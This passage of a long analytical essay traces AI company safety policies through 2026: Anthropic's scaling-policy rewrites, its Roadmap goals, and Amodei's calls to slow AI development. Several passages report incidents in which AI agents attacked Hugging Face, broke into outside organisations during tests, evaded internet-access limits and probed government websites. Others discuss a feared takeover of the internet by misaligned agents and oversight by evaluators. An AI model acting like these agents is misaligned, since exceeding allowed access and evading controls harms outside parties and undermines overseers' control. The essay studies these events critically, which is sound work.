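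Like other trigger commitments, the policy seems to need no forecast, since a company that guesses the year wrong hasn't broken its word.

A threshold still requires a forecast, because a company has to know it is close before it gets there. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic wanted a sixfold margin of effective compute between its current models and each threshold. At the growth rate Aschenbrenner estimated, that margin provides about nine months of warning. This is a short-range forecast measured in compute instead of years, and Anthropic found it difficult to make. In an October 2024 review, it admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict the margin with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). In version 2.0 of the policy, published the same day, Anthropic asked only for informal estimates of how further progress would change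 the test results.

Version 2.0 also extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to keep running tests when they should have been improving them. That is plausible, but in the same month Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, which was a reason to test more often. But Anthropic also required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so they would come sooner if progress accelerated.

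The forecast also determines how expensive the promise is. Suppose, as before, that work on a safeguard starts at time *s* and takes *L* years, and that *T* is now the time when a model reaches the threshold. A company that keeps its promise has to pause for

$$\text{pause} = \max(0,\ s + L - T).$$

If the safeguard takes five years and the model arrives in two, the promise requires the company to stop for three years, but it requires no pause if the model arrives in ten. By leaving ASL-4 for later, Anthropic was therefore betting that it would have enough time between ASL-3 and ASL-4 to work out and build the safeguards.

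### The ASL-3 protections of May 2025

For ASL-3 there was enough time. Anthropic published its plans in October 2024, before it needed the safeguards. To prevent misuse, it planned four layers of defence:

- access rules for different kinds of user
- classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen questions and answers as they pass
- slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards
- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules

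To protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, Anthropic planned to require more than one person to authorise access and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

Anthropic activated the protections in May 2025, seven months after publishing the plans. That is less than the nine months of warning that a sixfold margin would give, although some of the work had started before the plans were published. The company says the RSP pushed it to develop better classifiers.

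Anthropic activated the protections without being sure that a model had crossed the threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

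Anthropic deserves credit for cautiously treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. This uncertainty was a good reason to turn on its own safeguards. But Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and uncertainty about whether a model has reached one is a weak argument for regulating everyone else.

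Anthropic also relaxed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it had to meet that standard. Since version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few skilled employees. The argument is reasonable, but the change shows that a company can meet an if-then commitment partly by weakening the safeguards it requires.

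The ASL-3 episode didn't test the promise to pause, because the safeguards were ready and, by Anthropic's account, affordable.

### What replaced the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do, from its recommendations for the whole industry.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for AI that can automate research. It recommends that any developer of such AI make a strong argument that nobody will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The argument should cover teams backed by the most powerful states and the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive. This probably requires security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic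 itself plans research into better security, closer monitoring, alignment assessments and tests of its safeguards, but says it can't guarantee safety on its own.

Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall risk from its models and explaining whether the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model that could greatly accelerate AI research:

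- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

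If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

These conditions depend more on forecasts than the old policy did. Anthropic has to judge what its rivals will "soon" develop, and it will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. OpenAI would have to make a similar judgment under the stop-and-assist clause of its 2018 Charter.

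The conditions also don't require Anthropic to delay in what may be the most dangerous case, when it and a careless competitor are both close to such a model. If Anthropic goes ahead mainly on the grounds that others would create the risk anyway, it must publish its reasoning and what it knows about its competitors. It must also get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. These steps would make the decision more visible without limiting what Anthropic could decide.

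Anthropic has since also changed the definition of "highly capable". In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress becomes, plausibly because of automation, twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

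Progress compounds, so doubling its speed squares the annual gain. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective compute by 9. At double speed, effective compute would grow by a factor of 81 in a year.

The threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose the annual gain would have fallen to 3 times without AI tools, and the tools keep it at 9. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, but the model doesn't qualify. Anthropic argues that the trend might simply continue in such a case, whereas the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It concedes that this has proved difficult to define. The definition matters because Anthropic's remaining duties to delay apply only after it decides that a model meets the threshold.

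In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, which it presumably would have been under any policy. By version 3.4, it wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

### Whether short timelines were among the reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Test results had been too ambiguous to make a strong public case that AI was dangerous. The political climate had turned against regulation. The safeguards for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that nobody can currently build security that would stop a top-priority operation by the most capable state hackers.

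All three stem from a collective action problem. If careful companies stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

The official explanation doesn't mention a date, but whether a safeguard is possible depends on how long a company has to build it. Anthropic said it wanted to change the policy before it reached the higher levels, and it had reason to think they were close. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that crossing it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence.

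Writing in a personal capacity, the employee who led the rewrite said the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build that in time without a pause, perhaps of years, or restrictions with much the same effect. He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause like this alone.

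Short timelines were therefore among the reasons, although the company's announcement omitted them. In the pause formula, *L* was many years and *T* might be two. Anthropic had used the possibility of early arrival as a reason to prepare in 2023, but by 2026 that possibility had made the promise to pause seem too burdensome to keep.

There is less evidence that a newly shortened forecast prompted the change. The employee had been arguing for it since February 2025, and over the following year Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI slipped by about a year. The employee described the rewrite mainly as a way to correct design flaws. One flaw was that concluding a model had crossed a threshold would have forced the company into a damaging pause, so staff were under pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He thought Anthropic's decisions had been reasonable, but said he had felt the pressure himself.

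### The objections

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. He also objected that Anthropic promises good arguments but decides for itself which arguments are good. He wrote that it is not a good sign if Anthropic can't name any red lines.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that its authors also reacted rather negatively at first, but points out that Anthropic isn't lowering any existing safeguards. The ASL-3 protections remain, and Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them.

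A pause by one company may achieve little if several others are months behind and unwilling to stop. This collective-action argument is a sound reason for an exception to the pledge in that situation, but Anthropic removed the general rule. The old policy already allowed for changes if competitors didn't make similar commitments. The employee answered that if Anthropic waited until the last moment to use such a clause, others would learn that safety commitments disappear as soon as they become inconvenient.

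He also doubted that such a policy would ever make a leading company pause for long on its own. If he is right, Anthropic gave up a promise it wouldn't have kept, and the new text is more honest. The old promise was still useful because the threat of a pause gave everyone in the company a reason to finish the safeguards. He accepted that the threat of public embarrassment is a weaker incentive, but thought more realistic goals would make up for some of the difference.

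### The Roadmap and its goals

The Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) lists those goals. Anthropic says it is plausible "as soon as early 2027" that its AI could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. This applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic expects to have accomplished most of its goals by then.

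Like OpenAI's "this decade", this is a forecast of what could happen, and Anthropic gives no probability for it. But it concerns a much nearer date and a more definite event. Anthropic (2026) used the same words in the May version of the Roadmap and hadn't changed them by late November.

The goals are not binding. Anthropic wants them to be "ambitious, yet achievable", and hopes that publishing them will make departments with other priorities cooperate. The Roadmap is based on what the company thinks it can do, whereas the 2023 policy was based on the safeguards that would keep risk low and required the company to stop if it didn't have them.

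The table lists every goal, based on Anthropic's update log and *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of the original wording. Anthropic set the goals in February 2026 unless the table gives another month.

| Goal | Original target | Changes | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed by 2 April, with two projects |
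| Secure research environment, phase 1 (set in April) | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without the physical security |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output (set in April) | 30 September 2026 | Renamed "inference verification" | Achieved |
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished 29 March; in May Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
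| Policy roadmap for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Completed by 8 July |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Publication rule reworded in July | Retired 19 October with no dated replacement |
| Internal red-teaming that matches the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed 6 October 2026 |
| Fully automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| "Eyes on everything": central, AI-analysed records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
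| Security improvements across the board | 1 July 2027 | Data-centre and platform security added in October | Open |
| Policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators (set in October) | 15 December 2026 | None | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development (set in October) | 15 January 2027 | None | Open |

Anthropic has completed four of the eight goals from February and retired one. The other three remain open. Two of the completed goals were easy to meet because Anthropic only had to start a project or write an internal report.

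### Red-teaming: finished early

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already had a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and wanted an internal red-teaming method at least as good as all the bounty's participants combined. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, because this was a research problem.

Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties the company ran between April and September 2026 on its biological weapons classifiers. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of classifiers, or 24 combinations. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

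This is the strongest result on the Roadmap. Anthropic set the test in advance and finished almost three months early. But the published summary covers biological weapons, while the goal also mentioned chemical ones. Anthropic also hadn't published a detailed account when it recorded the result. Beating paid volunteers doesn't show the system can match a state-sponsored team, which was the longer-term ambition behind the goal. Anthropic still has to fix whatever weaknesses the system finds.

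### Secure research: delayed, then broadly achieved

The secure research project was an attempt to find out what Anthropic's work would look like under extreme security, for example on networks cut off from the internet, and how much such security would slow researchers down. In the first phase, Anthropic only had to list the components it would need and make a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

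In May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months. It wanted to use the staff and resources for its broader security improvements, which it expected to bring more benefit sooner. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". The forecast clearly influenced this decision, which moved resources from an ambitious project that would probably finish too late to a more modest one that might be ready in time. This follows from the lead-time argument, but it also means that a short forecast can be a reason not to pursue the strongest protections.

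By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity and had begun using some of the controls, but it had mostly left out the physical security. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, so its view of isolation had apparently improved since May. Anthropic did more than the first phase required in some respects and less in others, so "broadly achieved" is a fair description. However, the log includes no figures for the loss of productivity, which was one of the main things the project was meant to find out.

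For the second moonshot, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. This would help expose an attacker who had secretly altered a model after training. The prototype runs on live systems, and a related measure had already caught one harmless fault.

### Data retention: a report and no new goal

Anthropic lets some customers use its models without having their data stored, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. The company finished its internal report on this problem three days early. It had promised to either publish a further goal within six weeks or say that it wouldn't, and it said it wouldn't.

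Anthropic therefore complied with the goal's wording. It also said that a major project to improve data retention for some future models was under way, and that other internal processes would keep it moving. But the main reason for having a public Roadmap was to create pressure to finish difficult work, and outsiders no longer have a date to check on this topic.

### The alignment goal: retired

Claude's Constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. Under the alignment goal, Anthropic would keep the public text up to date, check samples of its training data against it, and assess its models' behaviour with the help of interpretability research. It would also test its own methods thoroughly, probably on deliberately misaligned models.

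In July, Anthropic moved its deadline for publishing an updated Constitution from 90 days after an internal update to 90 days after it deploys a model trained on that update. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it can delay publication. For example, if a model came out six months after an internal update, the public might see the text after nine months instead of three.

On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that the Constitution was current and that interpretability evidence appeared in all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. It had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking the training data, because the checks found nothing its existing reviews had missed.

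Dropping a redundant check can be sensible, but a check may find nothing either because the data are clean or because it is poor at finding problems. Anthropic could find out which by planting known violations in a sample and counting how many the check catches, but it doesn't mention having done so.

More seriously, Anthropic did not replace the goal. It said it needed time to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment, and promised only to keep updating the public Constitution. The Roadmap therefore had no dated alignment goal in the last weeks before "early 2027". Amodei's aim of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 isn't on it either. Anthropic still lists consistent alignment audits and other measures for upholding the Constitution among the things it expects to have accomplished by the time AI can automate research.

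### The dates against the premise

Anthropic set three of its February goals for completion by 1 January 2027, the start of the period in its forecast. It has met the red-teaming goal. The log contains no progress report on the other two, automated attack investigations and "eyes on everything", which had about five weeks left in late November.

The main security goal is due on 1 July 2027, three to six months after the earliest date in the forecast. It covers many improvements to protect the company's models and their training from theft and sabotage. If in February 2027 Anthropic develops AI that can do the work of a top research team, that model will be an extremely valuable target, and the company may not have finished the improvements.

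This doesn't contradict the Roadmap, because Anthropic expected to complete only most of its goals by then. Its list of what it expects to have finished doesn't include the main security goal. The company seems to have known that the date might be too late.

Whether the date is reasonable depends on how likely such a model is to arrive before July 2027, and Anthropic hasn't published a probability. At 5% the risk may be acceptable, but at 30% a date this late is hard to defend. The improvements will arrive gradually, so Anthropic would have some protection even if it were late. But meeting the goal in full might not bring Anthropic to the fourth RAND level, which it recommends for any company with such a model but hasn't promised to reach itself.

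Mowshowitz had noticed the mismatch in February. He found the Roadmap mostly high level, with aspirational goals on long timelines. He thought the commitments didn't reflect the risks of powerful AI as he understood them, especially those of automated research.

Anthropic could defend the July date with good reason, since a company can complete only so many projects in ten months and a deadline nobody can meet is useless. But if a company's safeguards take longer to build than its own forecast may allow, it can reduce the risk only by building them faster or developing its models more slowly, and the Roadmap does not promise to slow down.

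### A log that the company keeps about itself

Anthropic's log is much more informative than anything OpenAI published about its 20% pledge. The archive preserves the goals' original wording and dates and, in most cases, the company's stated confidence. The log also records delays, the reasons for them, and the correction of a mistyped date. Outsiders can see from it that the alignment goal is no longer listed and that the secure research project was delayed.

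But Anthropic chooses the goals, decides whether it has met them and can change them at any time. It says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. An outsider would find this hard to detect, because a company that is struggling with one goal can usually name another that deserves the resources more. Anthropic's May explanation for delaying the secure research project is believable, but a company would give the same explanation if the project were in trouble.

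Anthropic faces some checks. It shares the full Roadmap with all its full-time employees, so many people would notice a false claim. It must discuss changed and missed goals in its Risk Reports, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of those reports. About once a year, a third party also reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its safeguards are effective.

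The main security goal will be the hardest for outsiders to judge. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of the improvements on its list, but it has removed sensitive details from the public Roadmap to avoid helping attackers. This precaution is sensible, but it means that in July 2027 the public will largely have to rely on the company's own account of the result.

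## Short timelines as a reason to slow down, June to December 2026

Within months of publishing its Roadmap, Anthropic began to argue that AI development was going too fast. It had mainly used short timelines as a reason to start safety work early, but now it also used them as a reason to delay the technology.

### Rules for releases, then a letter about speed

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which included internal data on Claude's share of the company's development work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. The length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every four months, so a system that could handle two-day tasks could handle sixteen-day tasks a year later. Anthropic expected that if the trend held, AI could in 2027 do work that takes a person weeks.

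The same month, Amodei drew conclusions for governments in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws continued "for only a year or two longer", which would mean between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That range is about five months later than the one he gave in January, but in January he had said only that such AI could come that soon.

Amodei applies the lead-time argument to legislation. He argues that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses. He thought the government's first steps were already at least a year behind.

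Anthropic had previously supported laws that mostly required transparency, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. By June, Amodei thought the hacking ability of a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had made the form of the cybersecurity risk clear. He proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release.

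These rules would not directly limit the speed of development, because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing either. Amodei wrote that stronger measures might become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", but that he didn't want to get ahead of the dangers already emerging.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, find three claims implicit in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to address the danger.

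Preparing to slow down needs a weaker forecast than slowing down does. Suppose that developing the tools costs 1 unit and using them to slow down costs another 20. A slowdown prevents 100 units of harm if companies are about to automate research, and none if they aren't. If *p* is the probability that they are, slowing down immediately is worthwhile when 100*p* is greater than 21, so *p* has to be above 21%. Developing the tools now, and using them only if the forecast turns out to be right, is worthwhile when

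$$p\,(100 - 20) > 1,$$

so *p* only has to be above 1.25%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that governments would recognise the danger in time to use the tools. If they wouldn't, the option is worth much less.

### The argument for an extra year or two

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also made him fear that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

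His case therefore combines an incident that showed how misaligned agents can behave with a forecast that such behaviour could become catastrophic between March and September 2027.

Amodei also explained why he wanted to slow down in 2026 even though he thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. He said extra time is useful only if researchers have something to study. The models of 2023 could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compared working on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities and they used that time for alignment.

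The lead-time formula shows why the timing of a slowdown matters. Suppose that models worth studying appear at time *A*, the safety work then takes *L* years, and dangerous models would arrive at time *T*. If companies slow down after *A* and so delay the dangerous models by *d* years, then

$$P(\text{late}) = P(T + d < A + L).$$

A slowdown before *A* would have delayed both kinds of model, so *d* would appear on both sides and cancel out. This supports Amodei's view for research that requires advanced models. A pause in 2023 could still have been useful, because governments could have used the time to write laws and companies to improve their security.

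The argument also doesn't show that a year or two is enough, since that depends on *L*. If dangerous models would otherwise arrive in 18 months and the safety work takes three years, the work would finish six months late with one extra year and six months early with two. Amodei wanted to use the time for interpretability, better testing and what he called "operational excellence", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, but nobody knows how long those will take.

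### What Anthropic promised alone

Anthropic committed to only one part of Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators. Each company would give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process and the finished models. Amodei compared this to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Nolan (2026) reported the commitment in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* on the day Amodei published the essay.

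Embedded evaluators make it possible to verify a slowdown if companies agree on one, but they don't slow development themselves. The parts of Amodei's plan that would limit speed depend on other companies and governments. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress", which he said would partly require government support for legal reasons. He also wanted democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

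Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk also backed the call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern.

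Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also supported the proposal. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in September.

President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the idea as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Later in September, however, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The US government also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both measures could help verify or coordinate a slowdown, but neither limits the pace of development.

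### Pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work in 2026, mostly in response to things that had already gone wrong. The table is based on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an Associated Press report on OpenAI's September pause, and accounts of Amodei's announcement in November.

| Announced | Company | What it held back | What prompted it | Outcome |
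|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for deployment, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that kind | The Hugging Face attack and evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking ability | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Its models had broken into outside organisations during tests | The training pause lasted several weeks |
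| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Agents had evaded limits on their internet access and probed government websites | To resume once OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| November | Anthropic | First stage of training for its next model, and general release of new frontier models | No incident; time to improve security, alignment and the detection of misuse | Training due to start in January at the earliest |

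The August and September pauses didn't depend on a long-range forecast. A company whose agents attack other people's systems has good reason to stop them whether superintelligence is two years away or fifty. These pauses also had a natural end, when the company had fixed the problem or believed it had.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced when its September pause ended. In November it arranged for outside assessors to examine its largest reinforcement learning run and to analyse models during training, which suggests that large-scale training had resumed or was about to.

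### The delay of November

The six-week training delay comes closest to a commitment based on a forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that "at this most treacherous stretch of the journey" companies needed to slow down enough to develop AI safely. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan, reports that he thought AI could not yet build its own successor without human involvement, but might be able to soon. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

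Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period. If a newly trained model advances the frontier, staff may not use it for research on future models during that time, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

The comparison is apt because a fixed wait has a larger effect when the cycle is fast. If each generation of models takes *g* days to build and the wait adds *w* days, the speed of development falls to

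$$\frac{g}{g + w}$$

of what it would otherwise be. With a new generation every 60 days, a 14-day wait reduces the speed to 81%, and a 90-day wait reduces it to 40%. If automation shortens the cycle to 10 days, the figures are 42% and 10%. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models can keep working during the wait.

Six weeks is about a ninth of the one year that Amodei had hoped in September to gain at minimum. He called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of a lead that size, and a one-year delay would use up all of it. To gain a year or two, American companies would therefore need Chinese cooperation or export controls that lengthened their lead.

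### How much access evaluators have

Anthropic began to carry out its commitment on 15 October, when it announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

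Excluding the architecture is a significant limit. In September, experts worried that some designs let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and an evaluator who can't see the design may not know that the model is doing this.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. A separate METR project suggests that redactions could be a serious problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help others go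 faster.

His reason is consistent with wanting a slowdown, although it also suits Anthropic commercially. The project still produced a finding the public would not have learned from the company. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

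OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside assessors, which it introduced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work is more limited in scope and time:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it may explain publicly how OpenAI limited its work.
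- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire is analysing models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each project needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying this supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

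Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI cited the Accord but not the stronger pledge. He is right, since Altman endorsed employee-like access and OpenAI has so far provided access only for particular projects. OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase, so it could still fulfil the pledge later. Anthropic has come closer by giving METR a general risk assessment role, but both companies choose their own evaluators.

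### The two policy goals

In October Anthropic added two policy goals to its Roadmap. The first is to publish, by 15 December, a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including who pays them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. The second is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a framework for regulating the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to.

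The Roadmap didn't list either goal as complete on 24 November. Amodei's essay six days later covers both subjects. He wants laws on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* explains that, under the last of these, companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further. Amodei calls this "an early outline", so it probably previews the two papers rather than replacing them.

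### Whether competitors would follow

The most obvious objection is that a careful company will slow down while others keep going. Anthropic itself made this argument in February, when it dropped its general promise to pause. Freedom Bunker points to Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had supported Amodei's call.

Amodei replies that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that export controls and better protection against theft can hold China back. He also believes that good practices spread through competition for staff. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in it. Altman's quick promise on evaluators fits this account. But a company can admit a few evaluators without losing much time,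 whereas copying a training delay means losing ground to competitors. Amodei's reply is therefore convincing for a delay of weeks, but not for one of a year or two without an agreement.

### Whether the forecast is exaggerated

Someone who doubts that AI will soon build its own successors can point out that Amodei says it can't yet. His company also gains attention and investment from the idea that its products will soon be enormously powerful.

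Fist and Khan answer that governments should choose policies that would do little harm if the risk proved overblown. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period meets that test, because it would slow development by less than 4% if a new generation still takes a year. The 90-day version would slow it by up to 20%, so Congress would need more confidence in the forecast before requiring it.

### Whether the call serves the leaders

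Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company is winning the race whose speed he wants to set, and was preparing to go public when he wrote. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, instead fears outside regulation, arguing that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and that Amodei doesn't explain who would control the officials in charge.

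Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on technology companies to regulate themselves, which is why he wants legislation. In June he had also called for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions by regulators. These positions partly answer both objections. But a uniform speed limit tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. Anthropic's own delay gives competitors time to catch up, so it is better evidence of sincerity than the company's call for a speed limit.

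Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are large and he believes companies can build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Such an agreement would remove only his concern about authoritarian states. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, but Mowshowitz found no explanation of how the company would determine that.

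## Whether the forecasts held and whether the companies act on them

In March 2025 Anthropic said that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, so that forecast can soon be checked. No company has announced such a system. The other forecasts behind the companies' commitments either concern dates that are still years away or claim so little that events can hardly refute them. But outsiders who measured the pace of AI research in 2026 found it faster than some well-informed sceptics had expected.

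### What can be judged in December 2026

| Forecast | Source | What would refute it | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Greater than 10%" chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade | Anthropic, March 2023 | No single outcome | Open until 2033 |
| Superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | OpenAI, July 2023 | Nothing, in practice | Open until about 2030 |
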